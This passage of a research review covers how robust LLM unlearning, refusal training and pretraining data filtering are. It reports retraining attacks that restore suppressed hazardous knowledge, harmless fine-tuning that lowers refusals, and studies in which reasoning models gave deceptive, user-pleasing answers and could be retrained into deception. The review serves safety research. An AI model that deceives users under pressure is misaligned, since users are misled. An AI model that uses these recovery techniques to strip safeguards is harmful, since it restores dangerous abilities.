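That figure somewhat overstates recovery, because both accuracies include lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one recovered to 52.8%, a recovery rate of 88%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves the unlearned model with 27.8 of the original's 35 points, or 79%, so most of the knowledge would still have survived.

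Retraining still brought back most of the historical dates even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%. They were checking whether RMU might remove more if developers cared less about the model's other abilities, since Li and colleagues had balanced forgetting against keeping the model useful.

They got a different result with birthdays of invented people, which they had taught the model by fine-tuning just before unlearning. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods were below 35%. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35% is close to what a model that never learned them would show. Those two methods may have removed the birthdays, perhaps because fine-tuning makes shallow changes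 that are easy to undo. Tests that use freshly taught facts, as TOFU does, can therefore make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

The test can also miss knowledge that is still there. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. Deeb and Roger examined this by building a model in which they knew the facts had survived. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. They also trained it to keep giving other people's birthdays, so that it couldn't just stop answering all birthday questions. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. This is encouraging, but it is a single artificial case. A high recovery rate shows that knowledge survived, but knowledge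 may also have survived when the rate is low.

The test also doesn't suit every kind of knowledge. Programming skill, for example, doesn't divide into independent facts, and practice on some programming tasks would improve a model at others even if it had never learned to program.

### The form of a sentence

Recovery also depends on which text the tester uses for retraining. Earlier work had concluded that text closer in topic to the unlearned material brings back more of it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that similar sentence structure matters more.

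Yoon and colleagues first re-examined BLUR, a benchmark that sorts retraining texts by how close their topic is to the forgotten material. Its collections differed in size, so some models had received more training steps than others. BLUR also measured recovery at one fixed point, although scores rose and fell during training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every collection the same number of steps and took the best score along the way, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. Meaningless filler text restored forgotten Harry Potter trivia about as well as text about Harry Potter did. However, taking the best of many fluctuating scores raises the result for every text and may make the differences between texts look smaller than they are.

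Their main experiment used TOFU. After unlearning ten of the invented authors, they tried to recover those authors' full names by training on two sets of questions and answers. One set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born, and the other asked for the full names of different authors. In one comparison using gradient ascent, training on the questions about the same authors recovered no names even after many steps, while training on the questions about different authors recovered them within a few. This is surprising, because only the set about the same authors contained the missing names.

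Yoon and colleagues measured the similarity of two sentences as

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other) ÷ (length of the longer one)

Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one edit, and the longer word has four letters, so their similarity is 0.75. The questions about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors. The measure is crude because it compares letters and not grammar, but it does reflect the shared wording.

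This result may mean that unlearning had suppressed the model's response to a form of question, and that practice with that form reversed the suppression. Yoon and colleagues therefore reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning. They report that this consistently reduced recovery and made unlearning faster.

It is less clear how far the finding applies to weapons knowledge. The TOFU facts came from fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger found can behave differently from pretraining. Hu and colleagues also got a different result on WMDP after gradient ascent. Gibberish left the model at 25% on multiple-choice questions, while background text on related subjects raised it to 48% in English and 44% in German. A tester who doesn't know which feature of a text matters for a given model would do well to try several kinds before treating a failure to recover knowledge as a sign that it was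 removed.

### Changes that are harder to reverse

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, propose a reason unlearning is so easy to undo. They recorded a Llama model's activations as it read the forget set, then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. A few directions, the dominant components, accounted for most of the variation, while each of the many remaining minor components accounted for very little.

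Unlearning had mainly shifted the activations along the dominant components, and retraining moved them back, often by more than 90%. Changes along the minor components were more likely to last. From a simplified model of training, Xiao and colleagues derive the share of a change that retraining reverses:

share reversed along component k ≈ 1 − exp(−b·σₖ²·T)

Here σₖ² is the variance of the activations along component k, T is the number of retraining steps, and b is a positive constant. If b·σₖ²·T equals 3 for a dominant component, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a minor component with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining reverses only 3%, and reaching 95% would take a hundred times as many steps.

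Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that the training acts mostly on the minor ones. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which makes the output of one part of each layer as unlike the original as possible. They also tested MCU with an earlier technique, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which removes dominant components from the parameter updates. They used Deeb and Roger's retraining test, with facts held back. The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions.

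| Method | After unlearning (%) | After retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 |

MCU alone hardly protects RMU. The large improvements come from combining MCU with CIR, and with MLP Breaking, much of the gain comes from CIR. The best combination ends at 31.6%, not far above guessing, and lowers the MMLU score by less than half a point. In the same experiments, RMU alone lowered it by 12 points.

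This is a real advance on the methods of 2024, but it doesn't show that the knowledge was removed. According to the researchers' formula, changes along minor components become reversible with enough training, although they also argue that the training signal in those directions largely cancels out. Their main results also lack a never-trained control. In Deeb and Roger's birthday test, a model with no knowledge at all reached 31.2% after retraining. That was a different task, so the similarity to 31.6% may be a coincidence, but the result shows why the control is necessary.

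### When a recovered score is misleading

The retests above rely heavily on multiple-choice questions, and a model can regain the ability to pick the right option without regaining the ability to explain it. When Hu and colleagues retrained a model that had undergone unlearning with RMU, its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 31% to 48%, close to the original 52%. But its written answers, which GPT-4 had rated 5.9 out of 10 before unlearning, improved only from 1.9 to 2.2. Most still consisted of one token repeated.

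A second recovery procedure, adapted to how RMU works, had the opposite effect. It raised the score for written answers to 4.8 but multiple-choice accuracy to only 40%. The first procedure had therefore failed to restore written answers because scrambled activations were still interfering, not because the model lacked the knowledge to write them.

In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher had unlearned versions of Llama 3 explain their choices on questions where a recovery procedure had changed the answer. The explanation supported the correct option in only 40% of cases for models unlearned with RMU, and in 47% for a variant of RMU. In the other cases, the explanation contradicted the chosen option, did not support it or made no sense.

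Unlearning had damaged the models' explanations generally, so those percentages need a baseline. When the same models answered a question correctly both before and after unlearning, 60 to 63% of their explanations supported the answer. Explanations therefore supported recovered answers less often than the models' other correct answers, but the gap is smaller than it appears from the 40% alone. The samples were also small.

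Retraining can also raise a score by repairing a broken model. One of the models in the same experiment had fallen to about 25%, which is chance level, on both the biology questions and MMLU. After further training on material unrelated to biology, it scored about 54% on both. That rise is not evidence that the unlearning method had hidden biology in particular. Testers can detect this kind of general repair by measuring general ability before and after retraining, as Łucki and colleagues did.

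How much these false signs matter depends on the purpose of the test. Someone trying to misuse a model needs usable explanations, so multiple-choice accuracy can overstate how much danger has returned. But correct answers are enough to show that unlearning left some knowledge behind, provided that neither the retraining text nor a general repair of the model explains them. A model that gets 48% of four-option questions right, when guessing would get about 25%, has some relevant knowledge even if it can't write anything sensible about them.

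## Refusal training: changed answers over unchanged knowledge

RMU was meant to remove knowledge but mostly hid it. Refusal training isn't meant to remove knowledge, and a model can learn to refuse requests while keeping every fact needed to answer them. The ten biology texts that largely undid RMU also restored four-fifths of the score that another model had lost through refusal training, so that model had kept most of the facts.

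### A thin layer over existing abilities

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) examines what fine-tuning does to abilities a model already has. Fine-tuning might delete some, strengthen others, or leave them in place and add a small transformation on top, which the researchers call a wrapper.

Researchers trained small models to count how often certain letters appeared in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always appeared exactly once more than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one. Models that took this shortcut stopped giving correct counts of a, but gave them again after the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons. Deleting neurons can't teach a network to count, so the ability must have still been there, masked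 by something fine-tuning had added.

Jain and colleagues also tested models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned six models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. A control model that had seen no twists in pretraining received the same final training. After 30 steps, the six models put twists in 44 to 88% of their stories and the control in 31%. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, at 81%.

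Four of the six models had never fully stopped writing twists, so it is fairer to compare the control with the two that had fallen to 12%, where it also started. After 300 steps, those two reached 69% and 81%, while the control reached 44%. Nearly all these percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories, so chance could explain much of the gap. The models' prediction errors are better evidence, because they fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

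Refusal needs a more selective change, because a request's danger depends on the task as well as the subject. "Design a bomb" is dangerous, but "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are not. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built artificial tasks with this structure and ran supporting tests on Llama models. Safety fine-tuning made small parameter changes that mainly affected unsafe requests. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that maps some input directions to zero. Fine-tuning shifted unsafe requests towards those directions, so less of each request got through. The model had learned to sort requests, and answering the history question still required knowledge of bombs.

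Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, give a similar account of failed unlearning. They estimate what each parameter θ contributes to a harmful answer as

contribution = θ × (rate at which the log-probability of the answer rises with θ)

A positive value means the parameter promotes the answer. They argue that ordinary unlearning takes a shortcut by turning parameters that did little into suppressors, while leaving those that promote the answer largely intact. Their method limits changes to any parameter whose contribution was zero or negative at the start, which pushes the training to act on those that promote the answer. They also test for lost knowledge and for safe answers as separate tasks.

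### The first words of an answer

Refusal training also affects some parts of an answer more than others. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed this with two models that are now old, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The paper compared each model's safety-trained chat version with its base version, which had only been pretrained. Given 330 harmful instructions, the base version of Llama gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time and the chat version 0%. For Gemma, the rates were 85.4% and 2.1%. About 96% of the chat versions' answers opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I am unable".

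To find where the two versions differed, the researchers had both predict the same answers one token at a time. At each position they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = sum over possible next tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the probability that the chat version gives a token and q is the probability that the base version gives it. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the chat version gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base version 0.1 and 0.9, D is about 1.76. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 in one and 0.55 and 0.45 in the other, D is about 0.005. In both pairs of models, D was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Safety training had changed how an answer begins and had left the rest of it much as it was.

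The base versions could already continue a refusal once it was started for them. When the researchers began the models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Training therefore only had to make such openings likely, and Qi and colleagues point out that neither common form of safety training rewards more than this. Human-written example refusals open with the refusal, and a model that scores well by refusing at once rarely writes anything later in the answer that training could penalise.

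*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) also offers an explanation based on how models learn to write, which is that they tend to continue in line with what they have already written. A classifier can still detect a model's recognition of harm from its activations well into an answer, and *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this signal grows clearer as the answer goes on. Standard training does little to connect that recognition to the later words.

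Developers can make the change reach deeper into the answer. Qi and colleagues did this by training on examples in which an answer starts with harmful text and then turns into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages that suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard preference training, including deep into the answer. However, *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as concentrated in the first few tokens. In its own method, the model writes an assessment of the request before replying, and most of the change falls in that assessment.

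Many newer models reason in writing before they answer, but *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found little sign that they use this reasoning to weigh a request. In four open-weight models, Ri and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the model would refuse from its activations at the first token of reasoning. The AUC was 0.84 to 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. Ri and colleagues accept that an early decision can be a good one when the request is obvious, but no model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones when reasoning was switched on.

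### Fewer answers, nearly the same knowledge

If refusal and knowledge are separate, a treatment should be able to change one without changing the other. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) reports a clear case of this, although its aim was to remove dangerous abilities without harming legitimate science.

The method first records a model's activations on 2,076 legitimate questions, each the harmless counterpart of a hazardous one. It finds the directions that account for 95% of those activations' strength and stores them as the columns of a matrix V. It then adds a change C to a layer's parameters W in such a way that the layer's output for an activation h becomes

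output = W·h + C·(h − V·Vᵀ·h)

The bracket subtracts the part of h that lies along the legitimate directions. For example, if an activation has two numbers and those directions cover only the first, (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), and C acts only on the 2. With C restricted this way, the main version of the method uses gradient ascent to make text about hacking less likely.

In Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, compliance with direct hazardous requests fell by 91.4%, from 93 of 519 requests (17.92%) to 8 (1.54%). The model still answered all the harmless counterparts. Its accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%, or 26 fewer correct answers out of 1,987. Guessing gives 25%, so the model kept about 95% of its advantage over guessing.

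The multiple-choice score suggests that the model lost almost none of its knowledge, even though the count of refusals makes the danger look nearly gone. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing and doesn't erase the facts. The two tests measure different things, so they don't prove that the model kept the exact facts needed to answer the refused requests. But removing knowledge of hacking should have lowered the multiple-choice score much further.

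The other models' results help explain what happened. The table uses a second compliance measurement from the same work, in which Qwen starts at 22.5%.

| Model | Hazardous requests answered (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
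| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

The training contained no examples of refusals. Qwen already refused most hazardous requests, and making technical text less likely seems to have made it refuse more often. SmolLM3 had rarely refused such requests, and it kept answering them. Only Granite lost much of its knowledge of hacking, but it lost even more of its general ability, which looks more like broad damage than selective forgetting.

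Ronchetti also trained the treated Qwen model on more hacking text for 100 steps and saw no recovery in the multiple-choice score. This is weak evidence that the treatment lasts, because the score had barely fallen and had little to recover. The test also measured knowledge, although the treatment had changed the model's refusals.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes, without meaning to make it less safe. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, measured how this affects refusals. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on ordinary material from up to five fields and averaged each model's refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. The table gives the change in percentage points.

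| Model | Refusals before (%) | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1 | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1 | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5 | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less than before, but the size of the drop is hard to predict. Training on code cut one model's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6% and hardly affected another's. Each figure comes from a single run with one training recipe, and the averages obscure large differences between sets of requests. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on medicine still refused 79.5% of the requests in one set but only 22.1% in another.

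In a separate case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on one standard set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on medical exam questions changed little, from 52.5% to 50.6%. A developer who checked only the medical score would have missed the drop in refusals.

These models had not trained on deliberately harmful material, and Seth and colleagues warn against taking the lower refusal rates as evidence of new hazardous knowledge. If a fine-tuned model correctly answers a dangerous question that it used to refuse, it most likely knew the answer all along. But a refusal rate doesn't measure the quality of the new answers. In response to one request, the medical model repeated a stock sentence about regulations, which was neither a refusal nor an answer.

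### Deception trained away and restored

Safety fine-tuning also targets behaviours that have little to do with dangerous facts. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, studied two open-weight reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They count an answer as deceptive if the model gives it under pressure but contradicts it when asked neutrally. In most of their tests, they applied pressure by telling the model to please the user, then giving it a question and the user's wrong guess. For example, QwQ wrote the correct place of Concorde's assembly in its reasoning but then agreed with the user's mistake.

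Tang and Khanna collected questions that a model answered correctly when asked plainly but incorrectly under pressure. They then trained the model to give its own honest answer under pressure too, after reasoning in which it identifies the pressure and rejects it. On new questions, deceptive answers fell from 66.6% to 1.0% in QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% in the DeepSeek model. Both models became about as accurate under pressure as they were without it.

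A simpler version of the training omitted the full method's line about the pressure and its examples of harmless instructions. It removed deception just as well, but the models began to ignore their instructions more generally. When told to keep a surprise secret, for instance, each model did so in only 2 of 30 cases, compared with 27 and 28 before training and 28 and 25 with the full method. Standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge didn't detect this damage.

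The researchers then trained the treated models on ten examples of deceptive answers. This table gives the share of answers that an automatic text matcher flagged as deceptive. The matcher overcounts somewhat.

| Model | Original (%) | After honesty training (%) | After ten examples from the honesty training (%) | After ten examples from new questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 71.1 | 2.9 | 59.3 | 71.8 |
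| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.1 | 6.8 | 78.6 | 77.7 |

So the honesty was easy to undo, but some of the new deception came from the ten examples, since the DeepSeek model ended up more deceptive than it had started. To estimate how much, Tang and Khanna gave the same examples to the original models, which then gave in on 44% and 31% of the questions on which they had previously held firm. The treated models had higher rates, which suggests that some of their old tendency had survived. However, these were by selection the questions on which the original models were hardest to sway. A model that had never been deceptive would be a better control.

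Tests of the models' activations suggest why so little training was enough. The activations still reflected the pressure, and the honesty training seems to have added an opposing shift in the late layers, which a few training steps could cancel. This added shift resembles the wrapper in the letter-counting models.

Harmless training did much less damage. After 100 steps on a model's own honest answers to related questions, the treated versions that Tang and Khanna tested were about as honest as before. This doesn't show that trained honesty is sturdier than trained refusal, because Seth and colleagues used much more varied material, while a model's own honest answers leave little for training to change. Tang and Khanna also built a version designed to resist attempts to restore the deception. It withstood ten examples, but in QwQ it failed at 25, and both models followed their instructions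 less closely.

### What it would take to remove a tendency

A clear test of whether a fact has been removed from a model is whether the model matches one never trained on that fact. This standard is less clear for deception, because an honest model still has to know the truth, and it has to know what a lie is to write a crime novel or recognise fraud. A model that no longer deceives will therefore always be able to describe deception.

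Finding that a model can still deceive on request therefore doesn't show that its deception was only suppressed. Tang and Khanna say the link between a context and a behaviour has to be removed. The natural test is to try contexts the training didn't cover. They tested the simpler version of their method with reworded instructions, questions with no instruction to please, and users who kept pushing back. Over three rounds of pushback, deceptive answers fell from 76.6% to 3.0% in QwQ and from 53.8% to 10.2% in the DeepSeek model. This is good evidence of a broad change in the models' tendency to deceive, provided they weren't behaving well because they recognised a test.

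Speed of relearning is harder to interpret for a tendency than for a fact. If a model quickly recovers knowledge, that can show the knowledge had survived. But a capable model that has never deceived anyone already has the abilities it needs to deceive, and ten examples may be enough to show it what its trainer wants. Relearning is therefore evidence of suppressed deception only if the treated model returns to deception more easily than such a model would learn it. The experiment with the original models suggests that it does, but is not conclusive.

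Refusal training also leaves a model with the knowledge needed to help with a dangerous request, whether it changes the model's willingness to help thoroughly or only in the opening words of its response.

### When refusing is enough

For people who can only send messages to a model on a company's servers, and so can't fine-tune it, the model's tendency matters most. Refusal training can change that tendency a great deal, as the fall in Llama-2's harmful answers from 68.6% to 0% shows. Refusals also last, because a model's parameters stay the same until somebody retrains it, whereas a patient's nervous system may adapt to a stimulator over the years.

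Leaving the knowledge in place has advantages too. RMU lowered one model's virology score to the level of guessing, which would be a serious loss to a medical researcher. A model trained to refuse can decline to help someone spread a disease and still explain how a vaccine works. If it refuses too much, the developer can correct that without reteaching it the subject.

Refusals are never perfect, so a developer may also need filters and monitoring, and has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. The case for relying on refusals is much weaker for an open-weight model, because anyone can retrain it and even harmless training may weaken its refusals. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own customers is in between, because it can repeat the refusal tests before release and repair any failures it finds. In the medical example from Seth and colleagues, merging in parameters from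 a safety-trained model took about four seconds and raised refusals from 57.5% to 72.0%, still well short of the original 87.0%.

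## Leaving the dangerous material out of training

A developer who worries that a model might hide dangerous knowledge can avoid teaching it that knowledge through data filtering, which means removing chosen material from the training data before training starts. If the filter catches everything, the model never learns the material, and this is the result that unlearning methods try to imitate.

### Models that never read the papers

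In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological weapons.

Checking hundreds of millions of documents closely would take a lot of computation, so the filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of key terms, such as "pathogen", which a language model had drawn up from the WMDP biology forget set. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier read the rest and estimated how likely each document was to contain unwanted material. It used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

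The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, which came to 8.4% of the main collection. This must have removed a lot of harmless biology, but O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss of ability in other subjects.

They also found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the questions right on the WMDP biology test. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, they scored each possible answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test.

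For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Like RMU, this method trains a finished model so that its activations on dangerous text no longer resemble the original ones. At first, filtering and circuit breaking looked about equally good. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and filtering on the second test.

The difference appeared when the researchers trained the models further on the WMDP forget set. They used 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps, far more than the ten texts that largely undid RMU. They estimated that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards.

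Training on ordinary Wikipedia text is more informative about masking. It quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores. The filtered models therefore hadn't learned the answers from Wikipedia, and the circuit-broken model presumably hadn't either, so circuit breaking must have left much of the knowledge in place.

Another experiment shows why test scores should be interpreted carefully even here. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn. Scores often went up instead. False text can't supply correct facts, so they suspect this training made the models better at guessing from clues in the questions.

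The unfiltered model was also fairly weak. The researchers trained it only until it got 50% of the public biology questions right, so there was limited knowledge for a filter to keep out. The results may not hold for much stronger models.

### Filtering single words

A filter that works on whole documents must either drop a long, otherwise harmless article because of one dangerous paragraph or keep the paragraph. Models can learn even from short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some French from quotations scattered across English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the closely related subject of biology.

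They labelled the tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into features that often correspond to recognisable topics. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it was next to a marked token and activated one. They then trained a smaller classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole training collection. The method has two versions, loss masking and removal. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces them.

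Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect as

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. The second figure is less exact than it looks, because it seems to come from extending the trend to models smaller than any in the experiment. Computation in this kind of training grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model used only about 870 times as much as the smallest.

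The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Token filtering preserved more knowledge of biology than document filtering that reduced knowledge of medicine by the same amount.

Next, Rathi and Radford trained the models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. A model treated with RMU started out worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models but reached the unfiltered model's level sooner. Token removal required 13 times as much text as RMU, loss masking 3 times as much and document filtering 1.5 times as much.

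The figure for document filtering is much less impressive than the result in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used different subjects, models and safeguards, so they aren't directly comparable. Medical remarks also turn up in many kinds of ordinary documents, and a model that has read enough of them is a poor substitute for one that never learned any medicine.

Filtering could also make refusal training harder, since a model may need to know a subject to recognise questions about it. After refusal training, the model with token removal refused about twice as many new medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary ones, but the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-removal model only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That may be enough for refusing,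 although the filtered models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another.

### Viral proteins and the price of relearning

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested how long the effects of filtering last in a different kind of model. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters. These models can help design drugs but also dangerous viruses, so some developers leave viral data out of training.

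The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. The strictest filter also removed close relatives of those proteins, for a total of 4.8% of the collection. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions of other proteins. The loss in performance on viral proteins grew with model size, as Rathi and Radford had also found.

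The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing sequences until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. They measured the computation this took in exaFLOPs, or billions of billions of arithmetic operations. The dollar figures below are for the letter-prediction task and use the researchers' rate for renting processors. The figures are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals.

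| Parameters | Predicting hidden letters (exaFLOPs) | Cost in dollars | Predicting effects of mutations (exaFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 1–1.50 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 14–15 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 47–79 | 4.8–7.1 |

Even the largest model needed less than 1.4 billion tokens, under half a percent of the number used in its pretraining. As model size increased twentyfold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, the computation required rose at least thirtyfold, mostly because each token takes more computation in a larger model. The number of tokens also rose because larger models, although they learned faster, had more to catch up on.

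Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share. The results may differ partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text in pretraining, so the same amount of relearning would be a smaller share, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, and their largest had 3 billion parameters, so it would be risky to extend their trend to models a thousand times bigger.

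The filtered models learned the viral sequences quickly because they had already learned a great deal about proteins. Fast learning doesn't mean they had retained the sequences, which they had never seen. A filter can therefore remove dangerous material and still offer weak protection once anyone can download the model.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 if the attacker has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues agree that computation is a small obstacle but expect getting the text to be a bigger one. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material could be harder. This argument is weaker for viral proteins, because most of the sequences are public.

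### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced an open-weight model that it had tried to keep free of hacking skills. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company noticed this later training steadily improved the model's ability to exploit software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it that.

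Moonshot traced the improvement to security content within its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports its modest stated aim, which was to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

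Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

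The later training raised the score by 57.2 points with the security material and 47.7 points without it, so leaving the material out prevented only about a sixth of the gain. This comparison shows what the same kind of training does with and without the material, which a comparison with Kimi K3 alone would not. But 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can modify, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in early November that the weights were available to download.

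### Abilities without an obvious source

The most natural explanation for the remaining 81% is that hacking mostly uses ordinary programming skills. To repair a flaw, a programmer reads unfamiliar code, works out how the program uses memory, runs it, studies the errors and tries again. An attacker does much the same until the last step. So a model that gets better at long programming tasks will probably get better at attacks, even if its training material doesn't cover them.

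But Kimi K3.1 Pro isn't proof of this explanation, because Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training. Kimi K3 could already exploit some flaws, and it may have learned about hacking in pretraining. More programming training could have made that knowledge easier to use. The filter may also have missed some material. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to leave the security material out of pretraining as well and repeat the later training. They could start with a much smaller model, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

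The protein study comes closer to that experiment. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well models rank the effects of mutations, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect ranking. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071, or 36% as much, for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both. Some of what the filtered models learned from other proteins evidently applied to viral ones, although the filter had left in non-viral relatives of the viral proteins, which may have helped.

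Further training on harmless data had a similar effect. The researchers trained the largest, most strictly filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap. However, the unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed 0.091 ahead, so general skill replaced only some of the missing knowledge.

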